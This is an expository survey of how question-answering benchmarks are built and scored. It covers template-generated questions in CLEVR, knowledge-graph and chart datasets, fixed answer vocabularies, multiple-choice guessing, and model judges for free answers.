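| Johnson and colleagues' system (2017) | 95.4 | 54.0 | 66.6 |
| FiLM (2017) | 97.7 | 56.6 | 75.9 |
| MAC (2018) | 98.9 | 57.4 | 81.5 |
| NS-VQA (2018) | 99.8 | not reported | 67.8 |
| LEFT | 99.5 | 56.7 | not reported |
| NeSyCoCo (2025) | 99.7 | 56.1 | not reported |
| *General models, not trained for CLEVR* | | | |
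| Ovis1.6-9B | 85.0 | 80.0 | |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 90.3 | 86.0 | |
| Qwen2VL-7B | 93.6 | 84.1 | |

*FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that lets the question adjust how a network processes the picture. After fine-tuning on questions written by people, the network could, for example, identify which shapes were partly hidden and which object was furthest to the right. It still failed when asked which shape would be most common if all the cubes were removed.

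*Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (2018), which introduced MAC, reports similar trouble with reflections, stability, relative distances and negative questions. MAC still answered many such questions correctly, and the paper attributes some of the errors to the small number of human-written training questions.

NS-VQA, which Yi and colleagues trained with 270 worked examples, was the best of the 2018 systems on CLEVR but scored well below FiLM and MAC on the human questions after fine-tuning. Its fixed set of functions suited CLEVR exactly, which probably made it harder to adapt to questions that need other functions. *MDETR* (2021) makes the same criticism of all methods that learn from CLEVR's chains, which it says tend to lead the benchmark but "fail to generalize beyond synthetic data".

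Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Visual Question Answering from Synthetic to Human-Written Questions*, show that much of the failure was a matter of language. MDETR trained on CLEVR answered 59.5% of the human validation questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 74.3% when GPT-4, which could not see the picture, asked MDETR up to twenty questions in CLEVR's template format and worked out the answer from the replies. MDETR could supply the facts needed for many human questions when another model rephrased them in the kind of sentences it had learned.

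The general models in the table come from *NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025). They are vision-language models, which learn from large collections of text and images rather than one benchmark. They did worse than the specialised systems on CLEVR but far better on the human questions, where their scores fell by only 4 to 9 points. Earlier general models were weaker. In Kim and colleagues' tests, GPT-4-vision answered 60.1% of the human questions correctly, and two versions of LLaVA answered less than 50% correctly.

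Kamali and Kordjamshidi also tested what limited a specialised system. With concepts learned from CLEVR and a restricted language for writing chains, it scored 56.1% on the human questions. When a vision-language model took over the recognition of objects and attributes, the score rose to 68.5%. Letting the system write ordinary Python programs instead of restricted chains raised it further to 87.7%. The second change raised the score more, so the restricted language had limited the system more than its recognition of objects and attributes.

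These results suggest that templates do the most harm when the same generator produces both the training and test questions, because a system can then reach 99% by learning 90 question families. A model that learned language from other data doesn't have this advantage, so its CLEVR score is a much better guide to how it handles people's questions, though an imperfect one. Qwen2VL beat InternVL2.5 on CLEVR but lost to it on the human questions.

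The general models may have had an advantage of their own. CLEVR and CLEVR-Humans have been public for years, and Kamali and Kordjamshidi warn that popular benchmarks may have been in models' training data. The scores in the table also mix two portions of the data, because Kim and colleagues found that the test portion of CLEVR-Humans was no longer available and used the validation portion instead. Current models are much stronger than those of 2025 and would probably score above 87.7%, in which case the set may no longer distinguish between the best ones.

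Training on templates can also help models handle people's wording. In *From Templates to Natural Language* (2025), fine-tuning language models on synthetic instructions for building structures made them substantially better at following instructions written by people, although they still performed worse than humans.

Kim and colleagues found weaker transfer in medicine. They trained a model on questions that a program had generated from radiologists' reports on chest X-rays, then tested it on questions written by clinical trainees and physicians. On questions with two or three possible answers, it scored 59.5% on one test set and 69.4% on the other. Using GPT-4 to query it with a series of template questions raised these scores to 67.5% and 73.9%. A change as small as replacing "where is the lesion?" with "which area is the lesion present in?" could make the model fail.

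### Questions over databases of facts

Templates are also common in benchmarks for knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things, such as a country and its type of government. To answer a question, a system usually must translate it into a formal query that the database can run. A benchmark therefore needs many pairs of questions and queries, and experts who can write the queries are expensive.

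Builders get around this by working backwards. A program picks a pattern for a query, fills it with names and relations from the database, and runs it to get the answer. It then turns the query into a rough sentence, and crowd workers make that sentence sound more natural. Linjordet and Balog (2022), in *Would You Ask it that Way?*, describe how several well-known sets used this method:

- LC-QuAD 2.0 has 30,000 questions, which workers paraphrased and checked in several rounds.
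- GrailQA has 64,331 questions, which workers paraphrased and other workers checked.
- CFQ, the source of the question about a man's sibling and a film's art director, has 239,357 questions made entirely by rules.
- DBNQA has 894,499 questions. Its builders extracted templates from two older sets, the larger of which had 5,000 questions, and filled them with other names and relations.

Template-based generation starts with a query, whereas a person who needs something from a database starts with a question. The worker who writes the question therefore has to guess why anyone would ask it. Linjordet and Balog add that the worker may not be fluent in English or know the subject. The resulting questions often follow the structure of the database. For example, "What is the government type of wallis and futuna?" presumably takes its phrasing from the label of the relation, where a person would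 more likely ask "What type of government does Wallis and Futuna have?"

To describe what was wrong with such questions, Linjordet and Balog had three researchers comment on 25 questions from each of DBNQA, LC-QuAD 2.0 and GrailQA. They sorted the comments into five dimensions:

| Dimension | What can be wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Errors, awkward word order, unidiomatic phrasing | "What is character role of Turandot ?" |
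| Form | Reads like a quiz or a command, or is long-winded | "astronaut gerhard thiele is associated with which space agency?" |
| Meaning | Mixes up categories, is too specific, or repeats a condition | "Was 6063 jason invented in eugene merle shoemaker" |
| Answerability | Has too many possible answers or makes no sense | "which organism was born on 1926-06?" |
| Factuality | Combines two questions or calls for a description | "What is a crescent?" |

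The example of a problem with meaning is a question about whether an asteroid was invented in a person. Better grammar wouldn't make the question realistic, because nobody who understood the words could want to know the answer.

### What happened when people rewrote the questions

Linjordet and Balog then sampled 250 new questions from each set. At least three crowd workers rated each question on the five dimensions and rewrote it if they saw room for improvement. Other workers voted for the best version among the rewrites and the original. A rewrite won for 541 of the 750 questions (60% in LC-QuAD 2.0, 72% in DBNQA and 84% in GrailQA). Workers had already paraphrased the questions in LC-QuAD 2.0 and GrailQA when these sets were built, so one round of paraphrasing had evidently left many of them stiff.

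The researchers ran seven systems on the original and rewritten questions, five trained on DBNQA and two on GrailQA. They left out LC-QuAD 2.0 because they found no papers with open-source systems for it. The best DBNQA system's F1 fell from 25.4 to 6.7, and the share of questions for which it produced exactly the right query fell from 16.6% to 3.6%, a relative loss of 78%. The two GrailQA systems lost much less. F1 fell from 54.0 to 45.2 for the better one and from 33.9 to 25.1 for the other.

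The contrast fits the CLEVR results. The DBNQA systems were trained on little besides questions from refilled templates, while the GrailQA systems were trained on questions from workers and also used BERT, which had already been trained on ordinary text. But because the two groups differ in both data and type of system, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. The DBNQA systems also started with low scores, and a large relative loss is weaker evidence on a score of 25 than on a score of 90.

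Some of the loss may come from the rewriting. One original question asked which past members of the group Labelle also sang a particular song, and workers replaced it with "What song is Patti LaBelle famous for?" The reference answer wasn't updated, so a system that answered the new question correctly would have been marked wrong. Linjordet and Balog mention this example as a failure of their quality control but don't say how often such failures happened.

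For the GrailQA systems, at least, the drop must come from the rest of the wording rather than from unfamiliar names, because the researchers gave these systems the same links between names and database entries for both versions.

Their idea of a natural question is also closer to good written English than to what people type. They count commands and grammatical errors as unnatural, but many real queries are ungrammatical fragments. "What is a crescent?" is an ordinary question, but they count it as unnatural because it calls for an explanation, which a database of facts is poorly suited to give. Like the program, the workers who improved the questions didn't need the answers, so their versions are more fluent but may be no closer to real requests.

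Cost helps explain why benchmark builders keep using templates. Linjordet and Balog spent about $1,000 on their 750 questions. At that rate, treating all of DBNQA the same way would cost more than a million dollars.

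## Answers limited to a fixed list

The people who wrote questions for CLEVR-Humans could ask only questions that one of CLEVR's existing answers would fit. In early work on photographs, people asked and answered questions freely, but the systems could reply only with an answer from a list.

### How question answering became classification

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, described their questions about photographs as free-form and open-ended, and ten workers answered each one in their own words. The systems they built for the task worked in four steps:

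1. Count the answers in the training data and keep the K most frequent, in this case 1,000. This list is the system's answer vocabulary.
2. Turn the picture and the question into two series of numbers and combine them.
3. Compute a score for every answer on the list, and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Return the answer with the highest probability.

Choosing an answer from a fixed list is classification, the same kind of task as sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. *Learning Answer Embeddings for Visual Question Answering* (Hu, Chao and Sha, 2018) gives two reasons for this approach. A program can check the answers, whereas free text often needs a human reader, and classifiers were outperforming systems that composed their own answers. But a classifier doesn't take into account what the answers mean, so it treats "running" and "jogging" as separate categories,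 no closer to each other than "running" and "yes". It also gives an answer for every picture, since one answer on the list always has the highest probability.

### The ceiling

Suppose a test has N questions, and the list contains a correct answer to M of them. If a system can only answer from the list, its accuracy can't exceed M/N, the share of questions the list covers.

For example, a system might have to choose from the answers "yes", "no", "2" and "white" on a test of ten questions. Seven questions have an answer on the list. The other three, which do not, ask for the brand on a can, the number on a bus and the name over a shop. A system that understands every picture perfectly would score 70%. One that gets six of the seven right would score 60%, and the score would not show that three of its four errors were unavoidable.

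Agrawal and colleagues' 1,000 answers covered 82.67% of the answers in VQA's training and validation data. Researchers later settled on a list of about 3,000 for VQA 2.0, the second version of the dataset. Teney, Anderson and colleagues, who won the 2017 VQA competition, kept every answer that occurred more than eight times in the training data, which gave 3,129 (*Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering*, 2017). About 7% of the training questions had no correct answer on this list. Most researchers discarded such questions, but Teney and colleagues kept them to teach the system to give every listed answer a low score when none was correct.

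Hu and colleagues counted how much of three datasets the most frequent answers cover:

| Dataset | Top 1,000 answers | Top 3,000 | Top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | 88% | 93% | 96% |
| Visual Genome | 61% | 72% | 76% |
| Visual7W | 57% | 68% | 71% |

A longer list raises the maximum possible score but doesn't necessarily improve the actual score, because the training data contain few examples of each rare answer. *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) compared lists of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 answers on VQA and got the best results with 2,000.

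On VQA, a fixed list of answers was enough to reach human-level scores. Singh, Natarajan and colleagues (2019) reported in *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* that a model limited to 3,129 answers could score at most 88.9%, while people scored only about 83% because they often word the same answer differently. But the list covered so much because the workers' answers were short. Agrawal and colleagues had told them to give a brief phrase rather than a complete sentence, and 89% of the answers were a single word. When *The Color of the Cat is Gray* (2016) converted the same answers into full sentences, the share covered by the 1,000 most common fell from 86.5% to 12.7%.

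### Which answers fall off the list

A fixed list of answers covers the smallest share of correct answers when questions call for more than naming something in the picture. In *Visual Genome* (2016), the 1,000 most frequent answers covered 64.1% of all correct answers, but 41.8% for "where" questions and only 18.7% for "why" questions.

Fixed lists also leave out names and numbers, since most of them occur only once. TextVQA, by Singh and colleagues, has 45,336 questions about text in photographs, a kind of question that blind people often ask. The answers include brands, times and a licence plate, "cu58 ckk". A system limited to a list of 8,000 answers could score at most 48.46%. A system that was among the best on VQA 2.0 scored 13.04% on TextVQA, and people scored 85.01%.

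One remedy is to let the system copy words from the picture. Singh and colleagues added the output of text-reading software to the list, which raised the highest possible score to 67.56% and the actual score to 26.56%. The later system in *Iterative Answer Prediction with Pointer-Augmented Multimodal Transformers for TextVQA* (2019) could build an answer from several listed or copied words. It scored 39.40% with copying and 14.94% without it.

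Classifiers can fail even when the correct answers are on their list. *DVQA* (Kafle, Price and colleagues, 2018) tested classifiers with 1,076 possible answers on questions about bar charts. When the answer was a label printed on the chart, the classifiers were right at most 0.10% of the time, even in a test whose labels were all on the list. A bar labelled "closet" in one chart looks like a bar labelled "branch" in the next, so a classifier can't learn what either word looks like. The later chart dataset PlotQA also includes computed numbers as answers, which no list could hold.

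Fixed lists also tend to leave out answers such as "It cannot be told". A refusal is included only if enough workers phrase it the same way. *The Color of the Cat is Gray* dropped rare answers such as "not sure" during conversion, and Singh and colleagues removed questions that most workers had marked as unanswerable. Yet they put the share of unanswerable questions in VizWiz, whose questions came from blind people, at 58%.

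### Multiple choice and guessing

Language models write their own answers, so they don't need an answer vocabulary. Multiple-choice tests still use fixed lists, with a short one for each question. The correct answer is always on the list, so the list raises scores instead of capping them. In 2015, Agrawal and colleagues' best system scored 58.16% when it chose from all 1,000 answers and 63.09% when each question came with 18 options.

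Part of the gain is luck. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly among n options on the rest. It gets all of the first group right and one in n of the second:

observed score = k + (1 − k)/n

A model that can answer 60% of the questions and picks at random on the rest scores, on average, 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 70% with four options and 64% with ten. A model that picks at random on every question averages 25% and 10%.

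The formula applies to a model that guesses at random among all the options whenever it can't work out the answer, but models can often rule out some options. If our model can always rule out two of the four, it guesses between the remaining two and scores 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 80%.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models gain from ruling out wrong options. It pooled the options from several questions about the same passage and asked the model to match each question with its answer. A model that recognises the right answer should lose nothing, but one that relied on the other options being implausible should do worse, because the pool includes plausible answers to neighbouring questions. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, five questions shared 20 options. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 3 percentage points and the small model Qwen2.5-7B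 lost 24. The longer prompt doesn't explain the loss, because when the researchers filled the pool with answers to unrelated questions, every text model did at least as well as on the original test.

### Taking away the question

Options can also give the answer away by themselves. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question:

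| Benchmark | Options | Blind guessing | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4 | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 10 | 10% | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 10 | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro has more options per question than MMLU so that guesses are less likely to be correct. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, and they evidently differ from the correct ones in ways a classifier can learn.

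The experiment shows that the clues exist, but not that models use them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) found that on legal exams, ten of twelve models gained at most 1.5 points from the options alone, though a few others gained a lot. Removing the questions that one model could answer from the options alone didn't stop other models from answering the remaining questions that way.

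Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, asked models to reconstruct hidden medical questions from their answer options. The best model reconstructed about a quarter of them. This may mean that the models had seen the questions in training, but distinctive options can also suggest what the question was.

### Taking away the options

Nananukul and Kejriwal also gave twelve models 2,576 medical exam questions with and without the answer options. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost between 24 and 40 points. By the guessing formula, a score of 82.3% with four options corresponds to knowing 76.4% of the answers, so blind guessing explains only about 6 of the 31 points lost. Much of the rest was probably lost because the models could no longer eliminate wrong options or recognize the right one.

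Some of the drop in scores when options are removed comes from questions that make no sense without them, such as "Which of the following is correct?" Nananukul and Kejriwal kept every question, but Chandak and colleagues removed those that weren't specific enough to answer alone or had more than one correct answer. On the remaining questions of GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores still dropped by more than 20%, and the best model tested got 60%.

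Removing the options also changed how models ranked. In Chandak and colleagues' tests, several of OpenAI's smaller chat models rose in the rankings, while some open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fell. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the lead of large models over smaller ones from the same company grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, and that two models specialised in medicine lost the most. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examined pruned models, from which developers have removed some parameters to save computing power. Pruning lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 90.0% to 86.8%, but the relative drop was about four times as large when the models had to write the answer.

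*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang et al., 2026) offers the best evidence in favour of multiple choice. It estimated the ability of 189 models from 14 multiple-choice benchmarks, taking into account which wrong options each model preferred. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.92 with Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between models' replies. Multiple choice can evidently separate strong models from weak ones, but it is less reliable for models with similar scores. On QuALITY, for example, gpt-oss-120b led Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points under ordinary multiple choice but fell behind when Eltahir and colleagues pooled the options.

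Answer options may help a model search for evidence, or only help it choose at the end. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, separated the two effects using systems that search a video in several steps. On the EgoSchema benchmark, the options helped one system almost entirely at the final choice. It scored 81.0% when it had the options from the start and 80.8% when it got them only after finishing its search. When it had to write its own answers, two model judges accepted 18.2% and 24.2% of them, respectively.

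A multiple-choice question also implies that one of its options is right. Eltahir and colleagues deleted the correct answer from some of their pools and told the models that they could answer "none". Seven of the eight open-weight models still gave another answer to 87–100% of those questions. Listing "none of these" as an option reduced such answers in every model, but it also made ten of the eleven models decline more answerable questions. In the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), models were far better at choosing a listed refusal than at writing one, but people who ask about something that can't be known don't list a refusal as an option.

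### Scoring a free answer

When answers aren't limited to a fixed list, a benchmark needs another way to judge whether they are right. Singh and colleagues quote a question that blind people ask, "what temperature is my oven set to?" If the reference answer is "350 degrees" and a system replies "350", the benchmark needs a rule for whether that counts as correct.

*Exact match* gives credit only when the answer is the same string as the reference, so "350" is wrong if the reference is "350 degrees". It takes little compute, and everyone who runs it gets the same result. Piercy and colleagues found that the official scoring programs for two video benchmarks accept a bare letter on multiple-choice questions but reject a correct choice inside a sentence. Kafle and colleagues also tried accepting any answer within one character of the reference, which nearly doubled one system's score on chart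 labels, from 12.8% to 23.6%. However, this rule would also accept the wrong oven temperature, "450 degrees".

*Word-overlap F1* gives partial credit. It combines precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the reference is "350 degrees", the reply "350" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67. "Your oven is set to 350 degrees" scores 0.44 because only two of its seven words match, while the wrong answer "450 degrees" scores 0.50. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that exact match and word overlap both miss many correct answers from language models, which tend to give long answers.

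VQA scores an answer by comparing it with ten human answers. The score is min(h/3, 1), where h is the number of people who gave exactly that answer, after a program has removed articles and punctuation and converted the text to lowercase. If eight people wrote "350 degrees" and two wrote "350", the reply "350" scores 2/3, while "350 F" scores zero. Agrawal and colleagues rejected softer measures based on similarity of meaning because these often group words such as "left" and "right". Their rule required about 10 million human answers, and it still counts "happy" and "joyful" as different answers.

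*A model judge* compares the reply with the reference answer and checks whether they mean the same thing in the context of the question. It would accept "350". Chandak and colleagues found that this method cost no more than multiple choice, even with a large model as the judge, because models write longer responses when given options.

### How well model judges agree with people

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on whether it has the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, where a program can check the replies, and measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. A small judge with the reference scored 0.97, and a far larger one without it scored 0.72. The multiple-choice version of the same problems scored 0.26. On science and general knowledge questions, judges with the reference agreed with human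 graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

Other studies report mixed results. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical test, an independent expert agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that a model judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. Nearly all the judge's errors were rejections of correct answers, for instance because they lacked detail. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) reports much worse agreement for a judge that rated a student policy assistant's answers from 0 to 2. Its agreement with people on correctness was 0.144 on Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected scale, and it rated answers more generously than they did.

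Changing the judge can also change the score. Piercy and colleagues had two models grade the same free answers to NExT-QA, a set of questions about short videos. The first accepted 63.2% and the second 54.0%. On EgoSchema the first accepted 22.6% and the second 30.2%, so no single correction would make their scores match on both benchmarks.

Even a perfect judge with a reference can mark a correct answer wrong if the question has several correct answers and the reference gives only one. Chandak and colleagues therefore filtered their questions. A language model first cut MMLU-Pro from 12,000 questions to 5,500, and human annotators then kept 493 of a sample of 800. The filtering reduced questions on law, psychology and history the most. The same filter would remove many ordinary questions, since workers found more than one answer for about half of the questions in Natural Questions.

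Requests for advice or explanation don't have one correct answer. Chandak and colleagues suggest that a judge could mark such replies against a list of criteria. *BLUEX v2* (2026) did this with open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. The judge's agreement with two human reviewers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69 and 0.64, compared with 0.82 between the reviewers. The judge's most common error was to give credit where the reviewers had not.

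## Questions about charts, 2017 to 2026

A chart question answering system takes a picture of a chart and a question about it, and returns an answer. In the first benchmarks, from 2017 and 2018, a program drew the charts, templates supplied the questions, and the answers came from a short list. Later builders replaced all of these with something closer to real use, but often changed several at once, which makes it hard to tell how each change affected the scores.

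Hoque, Kavehzadeh and Masry (2022) point out in their survey, *Chart Question Answering*, that reading a chart often means judging lengths, comparing values and doing sums, which software could take over. Blind people could also use such software to ask about charts they can't see. The task differs from answering questions about photographs in how a change to the image affects the answers. If somebody recolours a fire hydrant in a photograph, only the answers about the hydrant change. In a bar chart, as Kafle and colleagues noted, swapping two colours in the legend changes what the bars stand for.

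### Colour names and random nouns

*FigureQA* (Kahou, Michalski and colleagues, 2017) has a training set of 100,000 charts and 1.3 million questions, with smaller sets for validation and testing. A program picks random numbers, sometimes shapes them into a line, a curve or a bell, and draws them as a bar chart, a pie chart or a line graph. It names each bar, slice or line after its colour, so one question is whether Medium Seafoam intersects Light Gold. The questions come from 15 fixed templates, such as "Is X the maximum?", and every answer is yes or no.

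A template can turn an everyday idea into something much narrower. To answer "Is X the roughest?", the program needs an exact definition of roughness, so Kahou and colleagues used the total change in slope along the line:

roughness = Σ |sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ|, where sᵢ = (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) is the slope of the i-th segment

A line through the heights 0, 2, 1 and 3, one unit apart, has slopes of 2, −1 and 2, so its roughness, the sum of the absolute changes in slope, is 3 + 3 = 6. A straight line has a roughness of 0. Someone who asks which of two share prices was more erratic might mean the biggest fall or the size of the percentage swings, and a system would have to work out which. FigureQA defines roughness in advance, so a system doesn't have to interpret the question.

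Kahou and colleagues used generated data because it gave them reliable answers and control over difficulty. They conceded that real figures might be richer, and planned to test models trained on the dataset on real figures before extending it. They balanced the answers so well that a model given only the question scored 50.01%. Their best model, a network designed to compare pairs of objects, scored 72.40% on charts with unfamiliar colour combinations.

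DVQA covers only bar charts, but the answers to its questions can be labels or numbers. Kafle and colleagues generated the questions from 26 templates and labelled the bars with random nouns. They used the 1,000 most frequent nouns in a standard collection of English text and kept 500 others for a harder test. One question, for example, is about the accuracy of "algorithm vice" on the dataset "fear". Random labels stop a system from guessing from general knowledge, but they also mean the charts contain nothing anyone would want to know. The nearly 3.5 million questions have only 1,576 distinct answers.

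*Answering Questions about Data Visualizations using Efficient Bimodal Fusion* (Kafle, Shrestha and colleagues, 2019), from the same group, introduced PReFIL, a classifier that did better than people on both benchmarks. PReFIL chooses from a fixed set of outputs. For DVQA, 77 of the 107 outputs were common answers such as "yes", and the other 30 stood for positions of text in the chart, so PReFIL could return a label it had never seen before.

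On FigureQA, PReFIL scored 94.88% with familiar colour combinations and 93.16% with unfamiliar ones. On the 16,876 questions that people also answered, it scored 92.79%, compared with their 91.21%. On DVQA, it scored about 96.5% when given the exact text of every label, compared with 88.18% for people, but about 80% when it had to rely on text-reading software.

Kafle, Shrestha and colleagues did not conclude from this that machines could read charts. They noted that systems trained on CLEVR had done badly on questions written by people, and recommended that the next benchmarks use charts from real documents and questions from people.

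### Answers that need a calculation

For *PlotQA* (2019), Methani, Ganguly and colleagues took real data, such as diesel prices and rainfall, from the World Bank, government sites and other public sources, but used software to draw the 224,377 charts. They paid crowd workers 10 cents per question to write questions about 1,400 of the charts, with five workers for each chart.

Methani and colleagues reduced the resulting 7,000 questions to 74 templates, which a program filled in to make the benchmark's 28.9 million questions. Annotators had to fix many of them. For instance, one template combined with the variable "Race of students" produced a question about "the race of the students(%) of Asian", which they changed to "the percentage of Asian students".

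Although the question patterns came from people, the mix of question types probably doesn't reflect what readers of these charts would ask. About 82% of the training questions require reasoning over several values, but the workers were told to ask complex questions, and a template with more slots can produce more questions.

PlotQA's biggest change was in its answers. It has about 5.7 million distinct ones, many of them averages, differences or ratios that appear nowhere in the chart. In the test portion, 80.76% of questions have answers outside the fixed list that a classifier chooses from, so even a perfect classifier could score only 19.24%. The best earlier model scored 7.76%. The system Singh and colleagues built for TextVQA, which can copy words from a picture, scored 0.02%.

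The list does not explain all of these failures. A simple model that saw the question but not the chart scored 5.35%, far more than the TextVQA system, so that system was probably also badly fitted to the data. Methani and colleagues remarked that the comparison might seem unfair to models built for other tasks.

Their own hybrid system first decides, from the question, whether the answer is likely to be on a list. If so, a classifier answers. Otherwise the system:

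1. finds the bars, lines and labels in the picture;
2. reads the text;
3. arranges the values in a table;
4. turns the question into a query on that table.

The hybrid scored 22.52%, compared with 80.47% for people on a sample of 5,860 questions. A number counted as correct if it was within 5% of the reference. On questions with open-vocabulary answers, the system got 57.39% right when it only had to look up a value, and 14.95% when it had to reason over several.

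Small errors at the first step greatly reduced the system's accuracy. In one chart it drew its box slightly too tall and read a bar of 680 as 760, which is 12% too high. An error of that size makes any answer calculated from the bar wrong, though it would hardly matter when locating a dog in a photograph.

### Published charts and questions from people

*ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) replaced both the drawn charts and the question templates of earlier benchmarks. Its charts come from Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote 9,608 questions about 4,804 of them.

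Because human-written questions are expensive, ChartQA also includes 23,111 questions generated from the written summaries that accompany Statista's charts. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the language model T5 on SQuAD, one to pick a possible answer from a summary and the other to write a question to fit it. Some questions had nothing to do with the chart, such as "What province includes Cape Town?", so the researchers dropped any whose answer was missing from the chart's data.

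PReFIL, which had scored about 95% on FigureQA, scored 4.8% on ChartQA. The researchers' own systems, VisionTaPas and VL-T5, did better. Both received features of the chart image and a table that software had extracted from it. VisionTaPas selects cells from the extracted table and applies an operation such as a sum, while VL-T5 writes its answer as text. The accompanying table gives the percentage of correct answers after three kinds of training, on test sets of 1,250 human-written and 1,250 machine-generated questions.

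| System | Training | Human-written | Machine-generated | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionTaPas | ChartQA | 29.60 | 61.44 | 45.52 |
| VisionTaPas | PlotQA only | 25.12 | 38.80 | 31.96 |
| VisionTaPas | PlotQA, then ChartQA | 32.56 | 61.60 | 47.08 |
| VL-T5 | ChartQA | 26.24 | 56.88 | 41.56 |
| VL-T5 | PlotQA only | 22.08 | 19.84 | 20.96 |
| VL-T5 | PlotQA, then ChartQA | 40.08 | 63.60 | 51.84 |

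The results only partly support the idea that more realistic questions caused the drop in scores. On that account, systems did well on artificial questions and much worse once people wrote the questions.

### Why the scores fell

PReFIL's accuracy fell for several reasons. FigureQA's questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score 50%. ChartQA has open answers, which a classifier handles badly, and Masry and colleagues attribute the 4.8% to this. PReFIL also had only about 28,000 training questions on ChartQA, compared with 1.3 million on FigureQA. The charts and questions changed too, so the result is very weak evidence of how well PReFIL handles people's wording.

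VisionTaPas scored 29.60% on human-written questions and 61.44% on machine-generated ones. The kinds of question in each set explain this gap more simply than who wrote them. Masry and colleagues told the workers to concentrate on compositional questions, which need at least two mathematical or logical operations, and visual questions, which refer to features such as colour or height. In a sample of 300 human-written questions, 76% were compositional and only 13% asked for a single value. The machine-generated questions all had answers that appeared in the chart's data.

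A rough check supports the idea that arithmetic was the obstacle. The researchers sorted 200 of the human-written questions by type, and VisionTaPas got 60% of the simple lookups right, almost the same as its score on the machine-generated set. The sample probably contained only a couple of dozen lookups, so this is suggestive at best.

Masry and colleagues say that people commonly ask questions about a chart's visual features, citing earlier research that included a study with 629 questions about 52 charts. People discussing a chart do say things like "the orange line". But the instructions to workers set the proportion of these questions in ChartQA, and they produced items such as "What is the value of the rightmost light blue bar?" Someone who needed that number would more likely name the country or year the bar stands for. The workers also had to supply the answers, so these are probing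 questions, like those in SQuAD.

Misread charts explain a good part of the errors on ChartQA. When the researchers gave their systems the chart's true data table instead of an extracted one, accuracy rose by 16 to 19 points, to about 60%. (They had no tables for the Pew charts, about a quarter of those with human questions, so this condition can't have held for all the charts.) Accuracy was still well below that on PlotQA, where VL-T5 with true tables scored 96.38% and 84.70% on the two test sets. The remaining gap could come from harder questions, messier tables or ChartQA's smaller training set, and the experiment can't show which.

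Masry and colleagues also trained their systems on PlotQA alone and tested them on ChartQA. VisionTaPas fell from 45.52% to 31.96%, which they took as support for their view that ChartQA has harder questions and more varied language. The results by question source cast doubt on this reading. VisionTaPas lost only 4.5 points on the questions people wrote but 22.6 on the machine-generated ones, and VL-T5 lost 4.2 and 37.0. If human wording had been the main problem for systems trained on template-based questions, they should have lost more on the human-written ones. Scores on those questions were already low and had less room to fall, which explains part of the difference, but VisionTaPas also lost a smaller fraction of its score on them.

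The strongest evidence for template questions comes from training models on them first. VL-T5's score rose from 41.56% to 51.84% when it trained on PlotQA before ChartQA, and it gained twice as much on human-written questions (13.8 points) as on machine-generated ones (6.7). Masry and colleagues traced the gain mainly to compositional questions without nested calculations. Presumably 20 million template questions gave VL-T5 practice in arithmetic, and ChartQA then taught it how people phrase questions. VisionTaPas gained only 1.6 points, perhaps because it can't chain operations. Template questions can therefore be useful for training even when they make poor tests, as in some of the CLEVR and instruction-following experiments.

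### Changing only the question

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test before building CharXiv, a chart benchmark. They took 174 questions from DVQA, FigureQA and ChartQA and made two altered versions. In one, they kept the charts and wrote new questions that departed from the templates. In the other, they kept the types of question and replaced the charts with ones from scientific papers.

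Most of the open-weight models tested, all known to have trained on DVQA and ChartQA, lost accuracy on both altered sets. The worst affected, SPHINX V2, fell from 63.2% to 28.7% when only the questions changed. Proprietary models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic scored about the same as before.

If the new questions had just been harder, the proprietary models' scores should have dropped too. Wang and colleagues propose a likelier explanation, that the open-weight models had trained on material too similar to the test. Similarly, on CLEVR, specialised systems' scores fell far more than general models' when people wrote the questions. With 174 items, each score has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so a drop of 34.5 points is solid evidence but small differences between models are not.

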